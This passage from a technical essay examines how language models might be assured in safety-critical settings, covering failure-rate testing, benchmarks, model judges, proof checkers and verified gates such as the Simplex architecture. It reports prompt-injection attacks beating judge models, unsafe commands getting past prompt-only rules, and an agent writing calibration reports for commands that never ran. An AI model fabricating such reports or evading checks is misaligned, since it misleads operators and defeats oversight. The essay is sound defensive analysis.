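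For conventional software, the initial belief can come from analysis of the code and from the developers' record on similar products. No equivalent code analysis exists for a language model. The developers' record is weak evidence, because Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar a new program is to an old one, and it is no easier to measure how similar a new model is to its predecessor.

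### What automated testing can reach

Testing in this way can be practical for a function that acts rarely, though it looks hopeless for flight software, which acts many times a second. If a model takes ten seconds to answer, one copy can work through the 29,956 demands for SIL 4 in three and a half days. Holding the required reliability fixed and allowing a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli calculated that the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system that takes ten inputs a second to 16 days for one that takes an input a month. They set slow systems aside because their subject was real-time software, but slow systems are the relevant case here because language models are too slow for fast loops.

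Even continuous operation requires less testing when decisions are infrequent. A model that suggests an insulin dose every six hours must get fewer than 6 doses in 100,000 dangerously wrong to stay below the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. About 50,000 failure-free simulated doses would support the claim that it meets this limit, and one copy of the model could produce them in six days. SIL 4 would take 50 million doses, which a thousand copies could also produce in six days.

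Bloomfield and Rushby write that black-box methods such as random testing give very low confidence in machine-learning components. The formula rests on five assumptions, and all of them are hard to satisfy with language models. That is a better reason for low confidence than the number of tests required, which is a poor reason when a function acts rarely or slowly.

### Tests drawn from real use

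A system's failure probability depends on the mix of inputs it receives. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix in testing must be identical to the mix in use, not just similar. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a certain input switches on. The software looks perfect because its operating records contain no such input, but it then fails regularly for a new customer whose equipment sends it. The developer of another system told assessors that it did not depend on GPS, but when they switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

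The reactor's owner had a simulator that everyone accepted as representative. A grid company can simulate currents and voltages, and an insulin company can simulate blood sugar. But a language model also reads free text, such as an engineer's hurried note or a patient's account of lunch, which is much harder to simulate. Emergencies are also rare, so real records contain few examples on which to base a simulation.

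A model's answers can also depend on the setting in which it is deployed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured this effect on a model's preferences about countries. Changing the setting made a statistically significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons, and rewording the question did so in 10 percent. Preferences about countries are very different from switching decisions on a power grid, but the result is a reason to test a model inside the finished product, with the same instructions and documents it will have in use.

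### Independence and sensitivity to wording

The formula also assumes that test results are independent of one another, given the failure probability. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated what happens when an assessor slightly doubts this. The assessor's justified confidence at first grows with each pass, much as in the ordinary calculation, but then peaks and falls towards zero. This is because a very long run of passes starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the judge was missing failures, rather than that the system is excellent. In the extreme case of complete dependence, every test has the same result as the first, so a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands will pass any number of tests with a probability of about 0.9999.

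A test team can easily create such dependence by taking 30 cases and having a program reword each one 100 times. That gives 3,000 tests, but far fewer than 3,000 independent pieces of evidence. *SecJev* (2026) found that models gave the same answer to two wordings of a question in 95 to 98 percent of cases. It tested 1,400 questions about computer security on models of four sizes, the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters.

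Rewording lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it changed 15 to 38 answers per model from right to wrong, or about 1 to 3 percent of the pairs. Changing the order of the answer options also moved accuracy by less than a point and changed 1 to 3 percent of answers. SIL 2 allows a failure rate of at most 1 percent, so passing a case in one wording does not show that a model can handle that case reliably enough for that level.

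*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain, and detected no statistically reliable shift in the average behaviour of four models. *SecJev* also found stable averages. But a safety claim concerns individual answers, which can change in both directions without changing the average.

To keep tests independent, Ladkin and Littlewood also require that the program be deterministic and carry nothing over from one demand to the next. The second condition is easy to meet by starting a new session for every decision. The first is stricter than the calculation requires. If a model picks its words at random, p is an average over both the inputs and the random draws, and the count remains valid as long as every test uses a fresh draw.

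### A frozen version

The count applies to one version of the system, and a version has to include more than the model's weights. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) had models imitate the participants in published studies, using three sets of instructions that differed only in wording. Across the three sets, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 1.3 percentage points on one study and by 13.3 on another. An engineer who rewords the instructions after the tests may therefore install an untested system. The same is true of changing the documents the model looks up or the tools it can call.

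Freezing all of this is possible, but the failure probability still changes when a hospital adopts a new type of insulin or a grid company connects a large battery. Researchers have paid little attention to how long test results stay valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified only 14 of 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems as mainly about validity over time.

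### A reliable judge of each answer

Someone or something must judge whether each test passed, and Ladkin and Littlewood require that this judge miss no failures. If the judge misses half of them at random, 2,995 apparent passes support a claim of at most 2 failures in 1,000 instead of 1. No number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the judge never recognises.

How hard the testing is depends on what the model produces. A simulator can check automatically whether a switching command overloads another line, but an expert has to judge whether a summary has left out the alarm that mattered. At five minutes each, 29,956 summaries would take one expert about 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Butler and Finelli warned that judging an answer often takes much longer than computing it.

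A second language model could judge quickly, but its scores would also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 ways of instructing models to grade answers. It looked at six features of the instructions, including how they describe the judge's role and how strictly they fix the format of the verdict. It found no wording that consistently brought different models' scores closer together.

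### No adversary

A failure probability also assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that an insider who knew the input for the hidden maintenance mode could disable the software almost continuously, however rarely that input occurs by chance. Prompt injection gives outsiders a similar opportunity with language models. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) built a program that searches for effective attacks, and it succeeded up to 73.8 percent of the time against models acting as judges. Failure-free tests on ordinary inputs do not show that a model can resist such attacks.

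### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Even if all five assumptions held, a perfect score on 1,000 questions would support only a claim of fewer than 3 errors in 1,000, which falls within SIL 2. A score of 95 percent means about one error in 20, which would barely satisfy SIL 1 even if it were the best result of any model or better than physicians achieve.

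The assumptions do not hold, because benchmark designers usually choose questions that separate good models from bad ones, and the mix of tasks in real use is different. A score also counts every error equally, whether the model misnames a drug's manufacturer or suggests ten times the right dose. The dangerous failure rate in use could therefore be higher or lower than the benchmark error rate. Part of the score may also reflect phrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four large open-weight models in English and Spanish and found that the gap between their scores in the two languages narrowed when each answer option was scored on its most favourable wording.

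Developers also test many versions of a model on the same benchmark and publish the best result, which is the repeated testing that Littlewood and Wright warned about. A claim about failure rate has to be much more specific, for example that one fixed version, with fixed instructions, handled 2,995 simulated overloads typical of a particular grid, and that none of its recommendations overloaded another line when checked in a simulator.

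## Whether language models can validate as well as summarise

A second language model could judge summaries much faster than an expert, though critics often object that language models can summarise but not validate. Whether that is true depends on which of three tasks "validate" means.

A *text check* compares a statement with a document. If a summary lists a penicillin allergy, the checker looks for the allergy in the patient's notes. A *world check* tests whether the patient is allergic, which requires more than the notes because a nurse may have misheard. *Engineering validation*, the kind used in an assurance case, tests whether doctors who rely on the summaries prescribe safely.

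### What each task requires

Checking one text against another requires only the two texts, and language models are fairly good at it. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), one model judged whether the patient's earlier records supported each fact in a discharge summary. A second model, which did not see those judgments, agreed with 88 percent of them. According to the paper, such agreement does not establish clinical correctness, because a fact can be true even if the records given to the model do not mention it.

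A false statement can also match its source. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, on simulated consultations with an interpreter. The interpreter made 20 errors, of which one scribe carried 11 into its notes and the other 12. Comparing those notes with the interpreter's words would not have revealed the errors. A source can also become outdated. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* counted 19 hallucinations at a Japanese hospital, and 12 were errors of context, mainly old assessment results that the model presented as current.

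So a world check requires evidence from outside the document, such as a sensor reading, a laboratory test or someone who knows the answer. Engineers can supply some of this by connecting the model to more sources. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe recorded all but 46 of 2,160 data points correctly, but one of its errors turned a prawn allergy into "nil known". The model also has to interpret correct readings in context. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that a model in Nairobi flagged an oxygen saturation of 95 percent as abnormal, although that is normal at the city's altitude.

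Engineering validation requires a statement of what users need and a trial in which they use the product. Language models can help engineers prepare for validation, for instance by reviewing an assurance case, but reading documents cannot replace running the trial.

### How often summaries invent and omit

A summary that only repeats what someone already wrote can still be dangerous because of what it leaves out. If it omits a penicillin allergy, the doctor may prescribe penicillin, just as if it had falsely listed no allergies. A summary that omits an alarm can mislead a grid operator in the same way.

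Such errors are common in products that hospitals can buy. *One note in three* (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. A companion paper by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, reports that 31.3 percent of the 565 resulting notes had at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. Two of the three scribes also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

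Several studies have counted invented details and omissions separately. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared 450 notes, sentence by sentence, with transcripts of the consultations. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) checked summaries of 100 emergency visits. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected physicians' comments on a tool built into a hospital's record system.

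Two studies used newer models. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared how well models and physicians wrote ward round records for poisoned patients. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) asked two clinicians to review suspected omissions from summaries of 25 hospital stays.

| Source | Material | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 consultation notes, 18 set-ups | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.5%) | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.5%) |
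| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency summaries, GPT-4 of 2023 | In 42 summaries | In 47 summaries |
| Kahl and colleagues | Comments on 147 chart summaries, GPT-4 of 2023 | 5 comments | 46 comments |
| *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* | Ward round records, GPT-5.1 | 0.24 per record (physicians 0.28) | 1.45 per record (physicians 0.68) |
| Lin and colleagues | 25 hospital stays, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not counted | 5.6 per summary |

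A rate of 1.5 percent of sentences can still mean frequent serious errors per note. Asgari's doctors classed 84 of the invented sentences and 286 of the omitted ones as major, meaning they could change the diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. That is about one major invention for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three notes. Some of the 18 set-ups were poor, and better instructions cut the major omissions in a set of 25 notes from 24 to 10. Williams's figure for inventions is probably too high for ordinary use, because 15 of the hallucinations filled gaps where names and other details had been removed to protect patients' privacy. Lin and colleagues' figure is probably too low, because the clinicians saw only the ten most likely omissions from each of two detection methods.

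Omissions outnumber inventions in every study in the table that counted both. Some omissions reflect disagreement about what belongs in a summary. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found 6 omissions in 50 drafts by a model. When six physicians wrote notes on those six cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the item the model had omitted. But the poisoning study suggests disagreement is only part of the explanation, because GPT-5.1 invented about as little as the physicians did but omitted twice as much.

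Real charts are a poor standard for checking a model's work because they contain only what somebody wrote down. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) therefore introduces 1,268 artificial patients whose findings are all known. The best of ten models missed about half of the clinically relevant findings when summarising a chart. A good doctor would also leave some of these findings out of a short summary, so this figure does not measure how often models make dangerous omissions.

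A summary that omits one word can mislead a patient. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) substituted terms in radiology reports and checked whether the models' plain-language summaries reflected the change. GPT-5-mini missed only 8 percent of disease terms, but it missed "suspicious" in 24 of 46 cases. A patient who is told about a spot on the lung but not that it looks suspicious may skip the follow-up scan.

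### Grading the failures

An error count gives a missing bunion the same weight as a missing stroke alert. Engineers distinguish such failures with failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). They list the ways a product can fail, then grade each by how often it occurs, how much harm it does and how easily someone would detect it in time.

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to clinical summaries. Eight experts from several disciplines drew up a list of failure modes from the literature and their own discussions, and defined five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. An open model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote 36 discharge summaries from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers marked up the summaries independently in two rounds. The final list has 14 failure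 modes. By the second round, agreement was moderate to substantial on which failure a passage contained and good on the failure's severity and detectability. The reviewers rated the method's usability at 79.2 out of 100.

This study shows that clinicians can apply the scales consistently, but four patients are too few to show how often a hospital should expect each failure or how severe failures would typically be. Williams's team published severity scores for its emergency summaries, on a scale from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), although only one physician assigned them. Errors averaged 0.57 overall, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Only three errors scored 4 or more, the threshold for permanent harm. One was an invented stroke in a patient with migraine, and the other two were an omitted stroke alert and an omitted eye pressure measurement.

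Detectability may matter most for omissions. A doctor who reads "stroke" in the summary of a patient with migraine has a chance to object, but if the summary leaves out an eye pressure measurement, nothing in it prompts the doctor to ask for one.

### The shift logs

Industrial plants have the same problem when one crew hands over to the next. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned operators' shift logs into structured records for the incoming crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. Its developers gave a model the whole log and asked for the whole record. Every output was formatted correctly, but none had content in every required section. An incoming crew might have seen no pending tasks listed even though the previous shift had left several.

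The developers then checked whether each field's value in the record was already in the log. More than half were, including times, severity levels and the operators' descriptions. In the new design, ordinary code copies those values. The model only makes judgements, such as which section an entry belongs in, and labels each judgement with the entry's identification number. Code then assembles the record. If the model returns a different severity level from the operator's, the code keeps the operator's and logs the discrepancy.

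This raised the share of complete records from 0 to 47 percent. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. This left a section empty, and it was unclear whether nothing had happened or the software had failed. The developers made the code record what it had checked and that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 73 and then 100 percent.

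Microsoft tested the system on 15 synthetic logs and did not ask plant experts whether the fields were the right ones, so this was verification without engineering validation. Completeness is also a low standard, because a record passes even if the model puts a gas leak in the wrong section. But engineers can inspect and test the copying code directly, so the case for copying by code does not depend on the 15 tests. Hospitals could use the same approach. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* reports that a model got the patient's age wrong in a third of 25 summaries, and proposes calculating the age before the model sees the data. Code could also copy the allergy list into every summary unchanged.

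### Using one model to judge another

Code cannot copy what it cannot identify, such as a passing remark in a ten-year-old letter. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, a proposal from the University of York, examine whether a second model could catch what the first one misses. Their example is the risk assessment before an operation. One model, in the role of anaesthetist, writes a brief on the patient's risks. Others write briefs as specialists in fields such as cardiology. A judge model compares them and gives a score out of 100, made up as follows:

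- 30 points for coverage, the share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist's brief includes
- 30 points for critical items, which the specialists define in advance
- 20 points for correctness and precision
- 10 points for putting the risks in the right order
- 10 points for matching the recommended actions

Suppose the brief includes nine of the specialist's ten risks but misses one critical item. It earns 27 points for coverage. Because the omission is a major miss, the brief gets only 40 percent of the points for critical items, which is 12. With full marks for the rest, its total is 79, in the "medium" band. A further rule caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person, so that good marks elsewhere don't hide a dangerous gap.

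Clegg and colleagues did not measure how many errors this catches, and they acknowledge that its main weakness is that both models can miss the same thing. Bleomycin, a cancer drug, can leave the lungs vulnerable for years to the high oxygen levels that patients normally receive under anaesthesia, and the resulting damage is sometimes fatal. If the anaesthetist model and the specialist model both overlook an old course of bleomycin, they agree, the score stays high and nobody reviews the case. The researchers also doubt that the judge calculates its scores the way it describes, and want ordinary code to do that arithmetic.

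Tests of judges suggest that the weakness is serious. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each a sound note and a copy with one error, and tested eight designs of judge. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) compared models with a clinician on 50 discharge summaries and found that most models' agreement with the clinician on important alerts was hardly better than chance.

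*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) reports that an expert confirmed about 98 percent of the omissions that its judge flagged. This figure doesn't contradict the point above, because it shows only that the flags were reliable. A judge that flagged only one of a hundred omissions would score 100 percent if that flag was correct.

Fox's team got better results by having a model first list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note, which turns a search for gaps into a series of text checks. The most sensitive version detected 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2 percent of sound notes. Listing facts seems to help less with writing notes than with checking them, since major omissions in 25 notes rose from 24 to 47 when Asgari's team had a model list the facts before writing.

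A hospital can detect more omissions if its doctors are willing to read more. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets a judge's sensitivity so that, on average, it misses no more than 15 percent of omissions, with 95 percent confidence. For long documents, this meant flagging 62 to 72 percent of source sentences, so a doctor who had to reread them all would save little time.

### Why more judges add little

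A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. Kohli measured r at 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

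The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine members agreed, they were still wrong in 9 percent of cases. Knight and Leveson likewise found that errors were not independent across 27 versions of one conventional program. In the bleomycin case, a second and third specialist model are therefore likely to miss the same line in the same letter. Stronger models have appeared since the panel was tested, and they presumably make fewer errors, but a hospital would have to measure whether those errors are any more independent.

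### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, computers can check the proofs that language models produce, so nobody has to take them on trust. In January 2026, people working with AI solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had the proofs checked by computer, according to the timeline kept by the Lean project, which develops a widely used proof checker. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes "tremendous progress in AI proving theorems" by the middle of the year.

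A Lean proof is written in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or a random number generator, so trust, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* puts it, "moves from the producer to the checker". A model may hallucinate a hundred false proofs before it finds a true one, but the false ones only use computing time.

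According to noze, people must still check that the file adds no assumptions of its own and contains no step marked to be proved later. They must also read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the intended theorem, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In safety engineering terms, this last check is validation, whereas the kernel's check of the proof against the statement is verification.

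So the objection that models cannot validate is much weaker when something else can check their output. An untrusted generator is harmless if a checker can test everything that matters about its output, has all the facts it needs, and can reject an output without causing harm. Mathematics meets all three conditions. Rejection is harder to do safely in a control room, where a power line keeps heating up while the model tries again, so a checker for physical actions also needs a fallback.

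### Which decisions have a checker

A checker can usually confirm some of what matters in a clinical or grid decision, but the rest depends on facts unavailable to it.

| Task | What ordinary software can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Copying allergies into a summary | Every recorded allergy appears | Whether the record is complete and correct |
| Suggesting an insulin dose | The arithmetic is right and the dose is below a limit | Whether the patient will eat the meal they entered |
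| Recommending a switching action | In a simulation, no other line becomes overloaded | Whether the simulation matches the real grid |
| Summarising alarms | Every alarm above a set priority appears | Whether a low-priority alarm matters today |
| Suggesting a diagnosis | The patient's age, sex and test results are not inconsistent with it | Whether it is the right diagnosis |

Checking a power grid switching command is the closest to checking a mathematical proof, because the physics of power flow is well understood and software can calculate the command's effect before anyone carries it out. Grid companies must still confirm that the breakers are in the positions shown, but they already need sensors for that, whether a person or a model proposes the command. An insulin dose is harder to check. Software can rule out a dose that would be dangerous for almost anyone, but a dose that suits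 a patient who is about to eat can cause unconsciousness in the same patient if lunch is late.

For a diagnosis, the checker is often a medical test. If a model suggests meningitis and the doctor confirms it with a sample of spinal fluid before settling on long-term treatment, a wrong suggestion puts the patient through an unpleasant procedure. But if the patient has meningitis and the model never suggests it, the doctor may not order the test. Similarly, a grid simulator can reject a bad switching command but cannot detect that the model overlooked a better one. Even a perfect checker examines only what the model proposes, so it cannot catch omissions unless something else determines what the output must contain.

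## Letting a model propose and a verified gate decide

A gate for physical actions, unlike a proof checker, needs a verified fallback to run or stop the process when the gate rejects an action. Engineers call this combination run-time assurance, and they developed it for other unreliable controllers.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the main controller is a fighter pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its collision avoidance system predicted that it would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system works the same way whatever is wrong with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues point out that once engineers have verified the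 gate and the fallback, they need not do so again when the main controller changes. A grid company could therefore keep the same verified gate when its supplier updates the language model.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It repeats four steps:

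1. Sensors measure the state of the process, and the unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The gate predicts where the command would lead, allowing for disturbances.
3. If the fallback could still keep the process within its limits from every predicted state, the gate passes the command on.
4. If not, the fallback takes over until the gate can safely return control.

The fallback can be much cruder than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to controllers built on large general-purpose models and requires only a simple, verified way to maintain or recover safety. The F-16's system has a single manoeuvre, in which it rolls the wings level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

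Designers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the state is safe again, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers and wear out its equipment. The F-16's system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

### The condition that the gate checks

A gate that only compares the current state with the limits acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is still allowed, but no command can prevent the crash. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so at distance d from the wall it is safe only if v² ≤ 2ad. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared and is 25 metres away, its highest safe speed is 20 metres per second. Similarly, a patient's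 blood sugar may be normal while the insulin already in the body is enough to push it dangerously low two hours later.

Let A be the set of allowed states and S a set of states within A. S is a safe set if a process that starts in S and runs under the fallback always stays in S:

x(t₀) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

How large S can be depends on the fallback, since better brakes make more states safe. Now let F(x, u, w) be the state that follows state x after command u and disturbance w. The gate accepts u only if

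F(x, u, w) ∈ S for every disturbance w that can occur.

Safety follows by induction because the process starts in S, every accepted command leaves it in S, and the fallback keeps it there after a rejection. If the gate checks only at intervals, it needs a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set that margin, which is to shrink S by the furthest the state could move in one interval.

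*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of this result for a design in which even the program that plans the fallback is unverified. Each proposal comes with a sequence of backup commands, and the gate accepts the proposal only after checking the whole sequence, which it then stores. If the next proposal is unsafe or late, the gate runs the stored sequence. In simulations without the gate, neural networks steering groups of F-16s caused a collision. With the gate, 15 aircraft crossed paths and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

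The proof assumes nothing about the controller, so it also covers a language model. It does assume that the gate's description of the process is accurate, that its list of disturbances is complete, and that the gate and the fallback run in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that an operating system fault that crashes either of them removes the protection. A proof of safety also does not show that the system is useful, because a gate that rejects every proposal would also be provably safe.

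### Barrier functions

Predicting the fallback's behaviour at every step takes a lot of computing. A control barrier function can replace the prediction with a single inequality. The function, h(x), is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, so it measures the remaining margin. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the condition that a command u must meet:

∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

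Here f(x) is how the process changes by itself, B(x)u is the change the command adds, and α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate at which it may do so falls as the margin gets smaller.

Suppose the margin is the gap between a power line's temperature and its limit, and α is 0.1 per minute. The line may warm by up to 2 degrees a minute when it is 20 degrees below the limit, but by only half a degree a minute when it is 5 degrees below. A line that always warms as fast as the rule allows approaches the limit without reaching it.

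A filter built on this inequality can correct a proposal instead of rejecting it, by choosing the permitted command closest to the proposed one. If a model proposes raising a generator's output by 60 MW, the filter might reduce the increase to 35 MW. This works for numerical commands but not for a breaker, which is either open or closed.

Such a filter's calculation may have no solution when the safety condition requires more than the actuators can deliver, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. A filtered system can also stay within its limits but never do its job, because it settles at an unwanted point or cycles endlessly. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses both behaviours.

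### Two lines carrying 150 megawatts

Two parallel lines, A and B, supply a city. Each is rated at 100 MW and carries 75 MW. A language model reads a maintenance request and proposes disconnecting line A. The gate calculates that, without line A, line B would carry all 150 MW, 50 percent more than its rating, so it rejects the proposal.

Researchers have built prototypes that work this way. In one example from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a model must submit each action in a fixed format. Ordinary software validates the action, applies it to a simulated network and calculates the resulting power flows, treating any line above 100 percent of its rating as overloaded. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trained a model to propose which lines to open during safety shutoffs, also in a format that existing grid software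 can check.

Now suppose a third identical line, C, is out for repair. The gate takes each line's status from the model's proposal, which wrongly lists line C as back in service because the model read an old repair schedule. The gate calculates that lines B and C would carry 75 MW each and accepts the proposal. When the breaker on line A opens, line B carries all 150 MW. The gate's arithmetic was correct, and its code could have passed every verification test.

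The gate should therefore measure whatever its decision depends on. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that evidence deserves trust because of its source, not because the model calls it trustworthy. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) recommends confirming the network's connections and the recording time and source of the data before running any grid study.

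A gate's instruments can also fail. The designers of the F-16's system had to ensure that a faulty navigation unit could not make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. A grid gate can compare measurements with one another to look for faults. If line C should be in service but its meter reads zero, the gate should reject the proposal and alert an operator.

### What the 2026 experiments counted

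Several teams have put fixed checks between language models and equipment. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analyses data at the Advanced Photon Source, an American synchrotron that produces intense X-rays for experiments, and can also move the motors that position equipment. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios that invited a dangerous movement, such as one beyond the end of a motor's range, and that should each have ended in a refusal. They gave every scenario to four models.

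Software checked every command before it reached a simulated motor controller. The five checks covered the permitted range, the limit switches, the size of the move, the speed and the duration. No unsafe command got through in 200 trials. When the same rules appeared only in the model's written instructions, unsafe commands got through in 15 of 200 trials. Nine of these were excessively large single moves and four were outside the permitted range.

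The researchers say the zero is true "by construction", because the software blocks any command that breaks its rules. It is therefore evidence that the checks worked as written, but not that the models behaved well or that the five rules cover every hazard. The 15 failures are more informative about the models and suggest that a prompt instruction is a poor substitute for a gate, although each model ran each scenario only once under this condition.

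Tripathi and colleagues also found that models wrote complete calibration reports, including file sizes, for commands that had never run. Their system now withholds a calibration report unless it has its own record of a tool running. A similar failure in a control room would be a model reporting that a breaker had opened when nobody had sent the command.

Since every APEXA scenario called for a refusal, the test could not show how many useful commands the checks would block. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, also tested whether useful commands were blocked. They connected an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 to a machine that traps charged atoms and controls them with lasers. The agent writes its own control programs. A filter first runs each program in a simulation and compares every hardware operation with limits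 the operator has set for each device. A program that passes gets a single-use permit, valid only for that exact program. Sensitive operations need a permit from a person, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

The team tested the filter with 1,932 programs, many of them written to get past it. The filter approved all 631 ordinary calibration programs. If these are typical of the laboratory's work, we can be 95 percent confident that the filter wrongly rejects fewer than about 0.5 percent of ordinary programs. The filter also rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit.

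That guarantee covers only the devices and limits that the operator has entered correctly, and some programs outside it passed the filter. The simulation omits some features of the hardware, and when a program's later commands depend on a measurement, it follows only one of the possible paths. Checking every path soon becomes impractical as measurements are added, since ten yes-or-no measurements already produce 1,024 paths. Wang and colleagues designed the filter for an agent that makes mistakes and do not claim it would stop a determined attacker.

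False rejections matter because people switch off a gate that gets in their way. The designers of the F-16's system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot expected that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

### Checking advice before anyone acts on it

Fixed checks can also apply to a model that only advises. *ADMITBench* is a framework for testing industrial advice offline, and it judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor but recommend a response that relies on a suspect flow meter. The model submits its recommendation as a structured record, which must pass five checks:

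- The record is complete and valid.
- The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
- The record addresses the hazard that matters.
- The action is within the model's authority and follows procedure.
- A simulation or a set of rules predicts acceptable physical consequences over a fixed period.

A recommendation that fails any check is ineligible, however good the rest of it is. Only eligible recommendations get an overall score, in which physical consequences have the largest weight, at 30 percent. The model cannot shorten the prediction period to leave out delayed harm. Recommending that someone verify a reading, wait or call a supervisor counts as a valid action when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority.

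The first release of *ADMITBench* covers a cooled reactor and a distillation column. It shows how to write such checks down, but Misra and colleagues report no results for any language model, so there is no evidence yet of how often models pass these checks. A pass would also depend on the plant description that engineers had written, and the framework's developers say it would not certify that a system is safe.

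### Actions that are within limits but wrong

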